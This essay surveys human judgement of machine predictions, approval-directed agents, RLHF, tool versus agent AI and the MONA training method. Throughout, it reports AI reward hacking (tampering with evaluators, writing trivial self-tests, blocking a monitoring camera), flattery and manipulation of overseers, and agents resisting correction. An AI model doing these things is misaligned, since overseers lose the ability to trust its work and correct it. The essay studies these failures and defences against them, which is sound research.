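# Machine predictions judged by people: gains, costs and effects on human values

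## What does it mean to have people judge machine predictions?

In human-judged prediction, a computer system (the predictor) estimates what is likely to happen if someone takes a given action, and a person (the overseer) judges how good that result would be. The overseer can also be a group, such as a city council. The main alternative is automatic scoring, in which a formula rates the results and the action with the highest score is chosen. AI developers choose between these arrangements when they train their systems, and so does anyone who consults a machine forecast before acting.

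### Prediction and judgement

Anyone choosing between actions has to settle what each one would lead to and how good that would be. Decision theorists combine the two answers into an expected value, which philosophers usually call expected utility:

EV(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

The sum includes every outcome that might follow the action. P(outcome | action) is the probability of an outcome if the person takes the action, and U(outcome) is a number for how much that outcome is worth. Under the standard theory, the person should take the action with the highest total.

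The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. The walker assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry without an umbrella to carry, 5 to staying dry with one, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has a certain utility of 5, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, taking the umbrella has a utility of 4 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker leaves it at home. The forecast and the walker's ranking of the outcomes are the same in both versions, so the choice changes only because the gaps between the utilities do.

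So a judge of uncertain outcomes has to know more than which outcome is better. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, make the same point about credit card fraud. A bank refuses a payment it knows is fraudulent and approves one it knows is legitimate. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use the word "judgment" only for the work of finding out these payoffs, and they assume this work takes effort because nobody knows all the payoffs in advance.

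They also assumed that only humans could do this work, which now looks too strong because AI developers routinely train models to estimate what people would prefer. How far anyone should rely on those estimates is still an open question.

### Who supplies the probabilities and who supplies the values

| Arrangement | Source of P | Source of U |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided human judgement | The person's own knowledge and guesswork | The same person |
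| Human-judged prediction | The predictor | The overseer, who looks at the predicted outcomes |
| Automatic scoring | The predictor, or plain experience where the formula rates actual results | A formula that people wrote or a computer learned from examples |

Human values enter in every row, since somebody has to write the formula or provide the examples. With automatic scoring, people decide in advance, and in general terms, how to judge outcomes they have not yet seen. An overseer looks at a particular outcome and can react to features that nobody thought to list. But overseers are slower and less consistent than a computer, which can apply a formula to a million outcomes overnight in exactly the same way each time. Some researchers nonetheless want AI agents to choose whatever action their overseer would rate highest, and call such agents "approval-directed".

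The table simplifies what happens in practice, where overseers often second-guess the predictor's probabilities as well as supplying the values. The split also holds only if seeing a prediction does not change what the overseer values, and that needs its own evidence. Not everyone accepts that U should be a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists incommensurable goods and risk aversion among the main challenges to the theory. An overseer can at least compare two predicted outcomes side by side and choose between them without giving either a number.

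### An example: two flood defences

A city might have to choose between two flood defences that cost the same to build. A flood would do $100 million of damage. Plan A leaves a 2% risk of flooding each year but displaces 40 households to make room for the embankment. Plan B leaves a 3% risk and displaces nobody.

Suppose the city uses a formula that covers only flood damage. Plan A has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 million = 2 million a year, and plan B has 3 million. Plan A ranks first, and the calculation leaves out the 40 households.

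A council member who reads the full prediction will see the displaced households and may prefer Plan B. Whether B is better depends on how much the displacement matters. Before counting displacement, Plan A is ahead by 1 million a year, or 25,000 for each displaced household. Suppose the council, after careful thought, would put the harm at 40,000 per household per year. The full cost of A would then be 2 million plus 1.6 million a year, making B better by 0.6 million, and the human judge would have corrected a real omission.

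The same council member can also judge wrongly. Over thirty years, yearly flood risks of 2% and 3% amount to a 45% and a 60% chance of at least one flood, but the council member may treat them as equal because both numbers look small. Suppose the careful figure for the harm is only 10,000 per household per year. The full cost of A is then 2.4 million, and A is the better plan. A council member who ignores the percentage point and picks B costs the city 0.6 million a year, even though the predictions were accurate.

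The city can add displaced households to the formula once somebody has noticed them and people have agreed how much they should count. But the next project will threaten a cemetery or a fishing ground, and the formula will be incomplete again. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) trace the difficulty to the fact that people understand their own objectives only implicitly. They propose having people rate outcomes and training a model on the ratings. This assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They concede exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer can be as hard as finding it. The flood decision is a mixed case, because people can easily notice 40 displaced households but would find it hard to weigh one percentage point of risk.

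*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) contains a theorem with the same structure. It compares a person who has machine information with a person who makes the best possible use of what they know alone:

improvement = value of the machine's information under perfect use − loss from the way the person actually uses it

If perfect use of a forecast would save the city 1 million a year and misreading it wastes 0.6 million of that, the city still gains 0.4 million. The right-hand side can also be negative, in which case the person would have done better without the machine. The two terms are not independent, since people may misuse a more informative machine more severely, so better predictions do not guarantee better decisions.

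### Feedback during training

People's judgements of machine predictions have two uses. A council that receives advice from a machine judges it to settle one decision, without changing the machine. Developers also use people's judgements to train AI systems, which affects how a system later behaves for every user. The system can then learn to make errors that the judges consistently miss.

Most such training relies on reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. A system, or "agent", takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the agent so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper on training agents with human foresight, give the usual objective, which is to maximise the expected value of

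r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because later rewards still count, an agent can learn to take an action that is rewarded only many steps later. The reward serves as U, and the agent's accumulated experience takes the place of P.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) provides a reward for helpful conversation, which has no built-in score as a game does. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard method. Developers first train a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. People then compare answers and mark the better ones, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which can score any answer. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores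 them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

RLHF involves less human judgment than its name suggests, because people judge only a sample of answers and a learned formula scores the rest. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". People usually judge the answers without a forecast of what would happen to a user who followed them, so they have to predict this themselves. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, scores answers entirely automatically. For instance, a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

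When a reward falls short of what its designers want, it can lead to reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as getting a high reward in a way that the designers would not want if they understood it. Rogero (2026) describes two early cases in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. In a boat-racing game, an agent drove in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race. In another experiment, an agent learned to hover a simulated claw in front of a ball so that a human observer thought it had grabbed the ball. The second case is more relevant here because a person was the judge. Replacing a formula with a human judge prevents some hacks but makes others possible, such as flattery, which raters tend to reward.

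Current language models do this too. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that could be exploited through shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. The exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, both models from 2025. Simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit reduced cheating by about 88% without hurting performance. However, models that rarely cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, and Rogero finds no remedy so far that keeps working as models become more capable.

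### Advice to a person who decides

Radiology is a simple example of the advisory use. Agrawal and colleagues quote an imagined machine report that gives a mass on a liver scan a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. To decide whether to operate for a closer look, someone must judge how good or bad it would be to operate, and to wait, in each of the three cases. The economists leave open whether the radiologist or a doctor later in the patient's care should make that judgment.

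Advice of this kind is of little use if the probabilities are bad, and the usual measure of their quality is the Brier score. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced it for checking weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over many forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

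Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they really believe. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster can't control the first term, and the second is zero only when f equals p.

The same algebra shows a limitation of the Brier score, which measures the quality of P and contains no information about U. A small error on a high-stakes question therefore receives the same penalty as an equal error on a trivial one. Suppose a predictor gives plan A a 2% flood risk when the truth is 3%. The expected penalty is 0.01², or 0.0001, which is too small to detect in any forecasting tournament. For the city, the mistake amounts to 1 million a year, enough to eliminate plan A's whole advantage.

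By this measure machines have caught up quickly. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes today's AI forecasters as usually general models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that leads them through a long research process. In March 2026 Kučinskas and colleagues reported that the best AI systems scored 0.103 on ForecastBench, a public benchmark, against 0.086 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. By July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus, but by a margin that could easily be chance.

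These contests mostly concern what will happen. A decision-maker needs to know what would happen if they took a particular action, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts such conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI. They are easy to get wrong even with plenty of data. Cities tend to build high flood walls where the river is dangerous, so past records may well show more floods behind high walls than behind low ones. A predictor that took P(flood | high wall) straight from those records would make the wall look harmful. The council needs the probability of a flood on its own river if it builds the wall, and a predictor can earn an excellent Brier score on ordinary questions yet be bad at estimating that probability.

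## Why keep a person as the judge?

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later helped to develop RLHF, proposed an alternative to machines that pursue goals. His "approval-directed" agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after thinking it over at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. In symbols, it picks the action a that maximises

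E[the overseer's rating of a after long thought]

A goal-directed agent would maximise the sum of probability times utility (P × U) over all outcomes. Here the overseer's rating replaces that sum, so the overseer judges both probability and utility, and the agent only has to predict the rating. It can usually do this without asking, so the overseer doesn't have to rate every action.

The overseer has to choose the rating scale carefully, because ratings must reflect the stakes, as the utilities did in the umbrella example. Christiano showed this with an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent also thinks the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the best action gets 1 and everything else gets 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives across. If a safe crossing instead gets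 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −1,000, crossing has an expected rating of about −9, so the agent takes the detour.

### Christiano's case for rating actions

Christiano's main argument is that judging an action takes much less wisdom than judging a whole future. Anyone who gives a very powerful agent a final goal has to find one that stays right however the agent rearranges the world. An overseer who rates actions needs to know only what the agent knows at the time. Christiano later gave the example of two boxes, one containing a diamond. The overseer only has to judge which box is more likely to hold the diamond given the agent's evidence, not find out which one does.

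He also argued that approval-direction locks in fewer mistakes. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, because once corrected it would stop pursuing that goal. An approval-directed agent will shut down when ordered to, as long as the overseer would rate shutting down above carrying on. It would accept changes to its design, or a wiser overseer, under the same condition.

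He also expected failures to be milder. If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent will do sloppy work, which people will probably notice. An agent with a badly specified goal, however, might work hard at the wrong thing and hide it.

This last claim is the weakest. It holds for an agent that considers a few ordinary actions, but a long enough search through unusual ones will find some that the overseer wrongly rates highly. Christiano proposed applying approval inside the agent as well. The agent would run a calculation only if the overseer would approve of running it, and no sensible overseer would approve of a search for actions they would misjudge. Some steps must still run without approval, since a computer can't consult anyone before copying a number from one register to another. Ordinary code and the agent's learned habits control those steps, so the safety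 of the design depends on where the code and habits came from.

A more practical objection is that machines can learn about the world from plentiful data, while ratings of an AI's decisions are scarce. Christiano replied in Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?* that an agent needs only enough ratings to confirm a few general hypotheses, for example that the overseer approves of actions that lead to what the overseer wants, and can infer the rest by watching what people do. This seems right for everyday requests, but it is less reassuring for unusual actions, where people's past behaviour is little evidence of what they would approve of.

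### The cap on quality

The main drawback, as Christiano acknowledged, is that an approval-directed agent's decisions are limited by the ability of whichever is less capable, the agent or its overseer. The agent takes an action only if it looks good to both. An approval-directed chess program makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, even when it could find better ones.

Leike and colleagues mention a case where having a person rate moves on sight would have hurt. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played its Move 37, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in its favour. A human overseer would have marked it down. They describe the difficulty as allowing such brilliant choices while ruling out "solutions" that exploit a bug in the simulator, since both can look equally strange to an observer.

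Showing the overseer predictions is meant to raise the cap. Someone who rates Move 37 unaided has to supply both P and U. U is easy in Go, where only winning counts, so the weakness is all in P. Given a reliable prediction that the move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the overseer can approve a move they would never have found. A council member who can't model a river can still judge a prediction that 40 households will lose their homes. The overseer's contribution is then limited by their ability to understand and weigh predicted outcomes, which for many decisions is much greater than their ability to foresee them.

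In Go, a human judge adds nothing once the predictor supplies the chance of winning, because the judge can only agree with it, and a formula could do that without human effort. The case for a human judge is strongest where a machine can foresee the outcomes but people have not settled what those outcomes are worth.

Christiano wanted the overseer to have more help than a forecast, so in the same Arbital essay he proposed using another approval-directed agent as the overseer's assistant. He was optimistic as long as the human and the AI together could evaluate the AI's actions. A person starts by overseeing a weak system. As the system improves, the person uses it to help judge the next one, so the overseer's ability to judge grows along with the agent's abilities. Each stage depends on the assistant passing on everything relevant that the agent knows. If it leaves something out, even an overseer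 capable of judging the action may judge it wrongly.

Another option is to replace the person with a prediction of the person. According to Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, if a machine understands people very well, the predicted judge might be better than the real one because it can think for longer. Paul Christiano worried, however, that very long reflection might change what the overseer cares about. A weaker machine will also sometimes predict the wrong verdict. Keeping the real person has drawbacks too. In a grant summary that Kumar (2016) published in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, Christiano wrote that meaningful human control becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI grows more capable.

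### Judging the plan now or the result later

Whether an agent that aims for human approval becomes a flatterer depends on whose approval it maximises, and when. Abram Demski set out this distinction in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), starting from a simpler problem. If an agent maximises the reward it expects to receive, it has an incentive to wirehead, meaning to tamper with whatever delivers the reward. A designer can remove this incentive by having the agent evaluate plans with its present utility function. The plan "rewrite my utility function to give huge scores" then scores badly, because the agent judges it with the function it has before the rewrite.

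In 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes retold Demski's comparison and extended it. An agent that maximises a future human rating gains by deceiving or manipulating the human, because a manipulated human gives high ratings. An agent whose plans go before the present human gains nothing this way:

- future rating: choose a to maximise E[the rating the human will give after a]
- present rating: choose a to maximise the rating the human gives now to the plan of doing a

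Suppose an overseer would give an honest report a 6 and a flattering, misleading one a 9. An agent that seeks the highest rating for its finished report writes the misleading one. A second agent must submit both plans to the overseer before acting, and an overseer who learns that one plan involves being misled might give it a 1. This works only if the overseer understands what the plan involves. Someone or something has to describe it, and a powerful search over descriptions could find one that wins approval by misleading the overseer before the agent has acted.

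Byrnes thinks human pride works in a similar way. He imagines Alex, who admires an honest man called Hugh and takes pride in being honest too. Alex would love Hugh's praise but doesn't try to win it by a trick, because as soon as Alex thinks of the trick, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it. Byrnes takes this to show that the mechanism can exist in a highly intelligent mind. It doesn't show that the mechanism is reliable, and he allows that Alex might deceive Hugh anyway.

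He sees two difficulties in building it. One is that a real person would be too slow to do the judging. People consider several plans a second, but useful amounts of AI work might need billions or trillions of evaluations, so a learned model has to judge in the person's place. Nobody knows what happens when the model's judgments differ from the person's.

Demski's article describes how a system could learn the wrong concept from human judgments. Suppose developers teach a system what "building a bridge" means by having people label examples. The intended concept fits the labels, but "whatever people labelled as bridge-building in this training set" fits them at least as well. More labels can't separate the two, since every new label automatically fits the unwanted concept. A learned model of approval could go wrong in the same way, by tracking recorded approval instead of what the overseer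 would actually endorse. Demski suggests asking people about made-up cases in which nobody is labelling anything, but the machine would then have to explain its concepts in terms people understand.

The other difficulty is that Christiano's cap also applies to an AI that judges plans by imitating its supervisor. Byrnes imagines an AI working on futuristic nanotechnology that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase means nothing to the human supervisor, so a faithful imitation of the supervisor can't evaluate the plan either. A goal-directed system could try the idea and see whether it worked. Byrnes doesn't believe that Christiano's chain of assistants solves this, and he says he has no solution of his own. Predictions would help if the predictor could translate the plan into consequences that the supervisor cares about, such as a cheaper battery or a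 poisoned river, but the supervisor would then have to trust the translation.

### Ngo's objections and the replies

In 2020 Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, criticised a closely related method called "myopic" training, in which an agent learns only from an immediate score. This amounts to setting γ, the weight on later rewards, to 0. The score then has to include the supervisor's estimate of everything the action will lead to. MONA uses a version of this method.

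Ngo thought that requiring people to judge actions before seeing the results would make training much harder. AlphaGo's developers needed only a short program that recognised a win. He estimated that the project would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merits of each move before rewarding it. Ordinary training also lets people judge a speech after seeing how the audience reacted, or a business idea after somebody has tried it.

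Nor did he think myopic training made an agent's thinking short-sighted. Write M(s, a) for the supervisor's approval of action a in situation s. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the long-run value Q of an action, assuming the best choices afterwards, satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Putting M in place of Q and rearranging gives

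R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

For any pattern of approval, there is an ordinary reward that makes the same actions best. If an action has an approval of 8, the best action in the next situation has an approval of 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the matching reward is 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. The action's long-run value is then −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, the same as its approval. If the approvals account for long-term consequences, an agent does well under either approval or reward by considering them.

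Alex Turner replied to Ngo that this kind of argument proves too much. Approvals drawn at random also correspond to some reward, yet nobody would expect them to produce an agent that seeks power. The algebra shows that the two schemes can describe the same best behaviour. But the safety argument depends on which mistakes a real supervisor is likely to make under each scheme, and the algebra doesn't cover those.

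Ngo's strongest point is that predicting an agent's plans can expose the supervisor to manipulation. He imagines an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, while a supervisor scores each paragraph before the agent writes the next. The agent plans a good novel that also contains pro-AI propaganda. To score the opening paragraph properly, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. A detailed prediction will include the propaganda, which may persuade the supervisor to give a higher score. A vague prediction avoids this, but the supervisor can't use it to tell a good plan from a bad one. Ngo expects the same problem in engineering, where a supervisor has to foresee which bolts a rocket will need in order to reward the agent for making them.

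Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, accepted the algebra but defended approval on other grounds. He argued that small errors in a reward can favour catastrophic behaviour, which small errors in approval rarely do. For instance, a person asked to approve each manoeuvre in the boat race would have rejected driving in circles. Both methods also require someone to predict an action's distant effects, because nobody can wait a century to give feedback.

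Shah's most important reply was that the overseer can let the agent act out a whole sequence, look at all its consequences, and then rate each action separately. This recovers much of the lost information. Ngo called it "semi-myopia" and agreed that it made the approach more competitive, but he thought it left room for manipulation. If the first ten actions manipulate the overseer into admiring the eleventh state, an overseer who has watched the whole sequence will approve of all ten. Shah answered that anyone worried about manipulation over ten steps should stop and evaluate sooner.

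By the end, Shah and Ngo had narrowed their disagreement to whether people can rate an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they could, because people mostly act on habits and rules, and because he expected the overseer, with AI help, to be more capable than the agent. Ngo doubted that such ratings could train an agent to find new strategies.

A separate predictor can show the overseer the consequences before the agent acts. It can also leave out details the overseer doesn't need. To judge the rocket, the overseer needs to know whether it would fly and what it would cost, but doesn't need to read every message the agent would send along the way. This weakens Ngo's dilemma for tasks whose results people can describe separately from the agent's persuasion. It helps little with the novel, because the text that might sway the supervisor is also the product.

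### Tool AI

All these designs let the agent act once it has the approval it needs, real or predicted. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) proposed AI that does not act at all. He helped run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, at the time, and was explaining why it would not recommend the institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He objected, among other things, that the institute assumed such AI would be an "agent", when it could be a "tool" like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another.

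Karnofsky describes two kinds of program, agents and tools, which both first calculate which action would do best on some measure. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool reports it to the user, along with the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause and the alternatives that also score well. He saw no reason for the report to be deceptive, since the program isn't designed to maximise the user's agreement. He also thought most existing software worked like tools, and that advanced AI probably would too.

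Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that most software acts without anyone's approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture by itself, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He also doubted that users could judge much from a report. A chess computer's full explanation of a move would be a tree of billions of positions. If a machine proposed a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, people couldn't check for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted.

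By 2016 Karnofsky was less confident. He had thought the distinction between tools and agents was a likely reason AI experts seemed unworried, but he came to think that no established field had really studied the risks (*Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky, 2016). The longer version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, also gives technical reasons. Reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and modern methods made it hard to see how a system reached its answer. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

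The fullest argument against keeping a person as the judge is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Its economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, an old result in computing about how the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose a machine needs nine hours to prepare a plan and a person needs one hour to check it. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, the whole job takes about 1.09 hours, and the check takes up 92% of that time. A rival who skips the check finishes in under six minutes. As machines get faster, the check takes up a larger share of the total time, so firms and armies will be tempted to drop it or let it become a formality. Branwen reports signs of this in the US drone programme, where the Air Force struggled to find enough pilots and operational pressure was turning some of them into rubber stamps.

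Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run or how long to think will learn more than one that passively receives its inputs. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it can do whatever a tool can. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan may well recommend using the AI itself, since the AI is one of its owner's most effective resources.

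### What the agents of 2026 show

Branwen was largely right about the economics. The leading models of 2026 work as agents that write and run code, use other software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies chose to build agents because it made business sense and users wanted them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would mostly inform people and leave them to act has not held up.

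The argument about intelligence has held up less well. Today's models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting stored text, without acting in the world. Branwen acknowledges that GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents after this kind of training alone. Still, today's AI forecasters fit Branwen's account better than Karnofsky's, because they act as agents when they research a question, even though the person who reads the forecast uses them as tools.

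This combination weakens Karnofsky's assurance about deception. A predictor that gathers its own evidence also influences what the overseer sees. Many systems that only answer questions were trained on human ratings, so unlike Google Maps, they have an incentive to please. The shortcuts Thaman observed suggest a further problem for a judge who sees only the finished report.

When people judge a machine's predictions, a city can let the machine do all the research and still vote on the flood defence. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much the vote slows the process. If a council deliberates for three months over an embankment meant to last fifty years, the delay is 0.5% of the embankment's intended life. But human approval can be too slow when decisions are made quickly. A trader who takes one second to approve an order is a thousand times slower than a rival's program that places it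 in a millisecond.

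## What does training on human foresight cost?

Amdahl's law matters less in training, because an agent that has already learned from people's approval can act without waiting for a person each time. The main drawback of this training is Christiano's cap on quality. An agent rewarded only for steps that make sense to people avoids bad strategies but also misses good ones.

Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind that included Rohin Shah, deliberately accepted this drawback when they designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They wanted to prevent "multi-step" reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high total reward through two or more steps that wouldn't benefit it separately.

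For example, a city might train an agent to plan flood defences, rewarding it for a cheap wall and few recorded floods. The agent first decides where to put the river gauges and later how high to build the wall. Putting the gauges on a hill earns no reward by itself, and a low wall would normally lead to recorded floods. But if the agent does both, the wall is cheap and the gauges record no floods, even if the city floods. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice the problem, so they won't correct a hack that goes unnoticed.

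### Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

In the usual objective of reinforcement learning, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the hill gauges get their credit from the later terms. The perfect flood record arrives as r₁, and training passes some of that reward back to the decision that made it possible. MONA drops everything after the first term and adds the overseer's approval of the action, A:

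r₀ + A

Approval here is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can therefore still learn long plans, but from the overseer's foresight rather than from what happens later.

Suppose the council can't see what use gauges on the hill would be, so it gives them an approval of 0.2 and gives gauges on the riverbank 0.6. The hill leads to a later reward of 1 and the riverbank to a later reward of 0.5. An ordinary agent with γ set to 1 adds approval and later reward, getting 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 for the hill and 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 for the riverbank, so it learns to choose the hill. A MONA agent compares only the approvals, so it learns to choose the riverbank. It does so even if the council suspects no trick, as long as the council sees less use in the hill.

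There are also versions in between. An agent with a planning horizon of M steps maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(M−1) r_(M−1) + A

An agent with a horizon of M steps plans that far ahead from its own experience and relies on the overseer's approval for everything after that. Setting M to 1 gives MONA, and an M that covers the whole task gives ordinary reinforcement learning. Lowering the discount factor γ also makes an agent more short-sighted, but it gradually reduces the weight of later rewards, while the horizon cuts them off.

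A longer horizon usually, but not always, makes an agent both more capable and more likely to hack. In a counterexample from the MONA paper, an agent chooses between two paths worth 91 and −91 in total. The rewards along the good path could be 1, −10 and 100, and those along the bad path −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead compares 1 with −1 and picks the good path. If it looks two steps ahead, it compares −9 with 9 and picks the bad one. If it looks three steps ahead, it picks the good path again. Because of cases like this, the authors could not prove that a short horizon rules out any particular class of hacks.

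### What the agent has a reason to influence

The MONA paper proves a theorem about incentives, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward the agent is maximising. An ordinary agent maximises all its future rewards, so it has an incentive to control every later state of the world and every later reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state that its action directly produces, the immediate reward and the approval.

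Since approval is on that list, the agent can still gain by making an action look better than it is. MONA therefore doesn't prevent flattery or any other hack that fits into a single step. The theorem also assumes that approval doesn't depend on what happens later. If the council waits for the flood record before it rates the gauges, a new chain of arrows leads from the gauges through the record to the approval, and the old incentive returns.

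Even an agent with no incentive to hack might do so by accident, or because it learned to elsewhere in training. In the AI safety podcast episode *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan raised Ngo's example of the propaganda novel with Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper. Lindner agreed that an agent which already planned to manipulate its overseer could score well under MONA. He argued that training is much less likely to produce such an agent, because the early steps of a hack usually look odd to people and earn less approval than normal steps.

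This claim is weaker than the theorem might suggest, and it depends on what real hacks look like. Gauges on a hill look odd, but a hack whose first step looked like good practice would earn full approval, and MONA would then reinforce it.

### Writing tests and then code

The paper's most realistic experiment used test-driven development, in which programmers write tests before they write the code. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, received a problem in plain English and wrote ten tests for it. A separate copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but it was not told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The first copy then wrote the code, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a deduction for length.

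Under ordinary training the agent learned to set itself easy tests. One problem asked for a program that removes consecutive duplicates from a list. The agent repeatedly tested that an empty list gives an empty list, and then wrote a program that always returns an empty list.

The scoring rules favored this hack. The tests counted for a tenth as much as the code, and each character of code lowered the score by 0.002. The trivial program is about 35 characters long, so it scored roughly 1 − 0.07 = 0.93. An honest program of 150 characters that passed nine out of ten demanding tests would score 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Easy and demanding tests can both receive the full 0.1 for correctness, which brings the totals to about 1.03 for the hack and 0.7 for the honest work.

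MONA used the same rewards as ordinary training but didn't pass the reward for the code back to the tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. Ordinary training ended with the higher measured reward, but MONA did better on a set of thorough tests not used in training.

By the arithmetic above, MONA should favour neither easy nor demanding tests, since either can earn 0.1 at the first step. Filan asked why the agent didn't write easy tests, since they take the least work. Lindner's best guess was that the model rating the tests also favoured thorough ones, although nobody had instructed it to. The team had not tried a rater that scored only correctness. MONA's success here therefore probably depended partly on the rater favouring thorough tests. Lindner thought this was a reasonable imitation of a person who can't fully check the tests but finds ten identical ones strange.

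The set-up was artificial in other ways too. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training. The agent also found a single-step hack, writing code that listed the expected answer to each test. MONA itself offered no protection against this, but the deduction for length meant that the hack did not increase the agent's reward.

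In another two-step experiment, ordinary training taught a model to use applicants' nationality in loan decisions despite a check meant to prevent it, while MONA did not. An auction experiment with several agents was inconclusive.

### Blocking the camera

To study longer plans, the team used a much simpler world, a four-by-four grid in which an agent can push two boxes into a hole. The designers want exactly one box in the hole, so a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. If it first blocks the camera with a box, the game continues and it can put both boxes in the hole. Playing as intended for 8 moves would earn 0.92, while blocking the camera and playing for 20 moves would earn 1.80.

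Approval came from a simulated expert that always plays as intended. The expert gave more approval to moves that left it with better prospects. It would never go on to deliver a second box, so blocking the camera earned no extra approval.

The agent played as intended with a horizon of one move. As the team lengthened the horizon towards the full 50 moves, the agent began to block the camera, at first only from starting positions where this took few moves, and eventually from all of them.

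The researchers then added random errors to the approval, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. An ordinary move towards the hole improves the expert's prospects by only about 0.01, so with errors this large, an agent that looks one move ahead can barely tell good moves from bad ones. It can compensate by planning far enough ahead to include the reward of 1 for a box, but if it plans too far, it discovers the camera trick. Lindner told Filan that the workable range with noisy approval was something like 5 to 15 moves. More noise narrows this range, because the agent must plan further ahead to be competent, while the trick takes as many moves as before.

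Lindner was surprised by how little the noise hurt. Filan objected that people's mistakes are not random, and Lindner agreed that systematic ones would probably be worse. An overseer who consistently liked the first step of a hack would reward it every time, whereas one who erred at random would reward it only occasionally.

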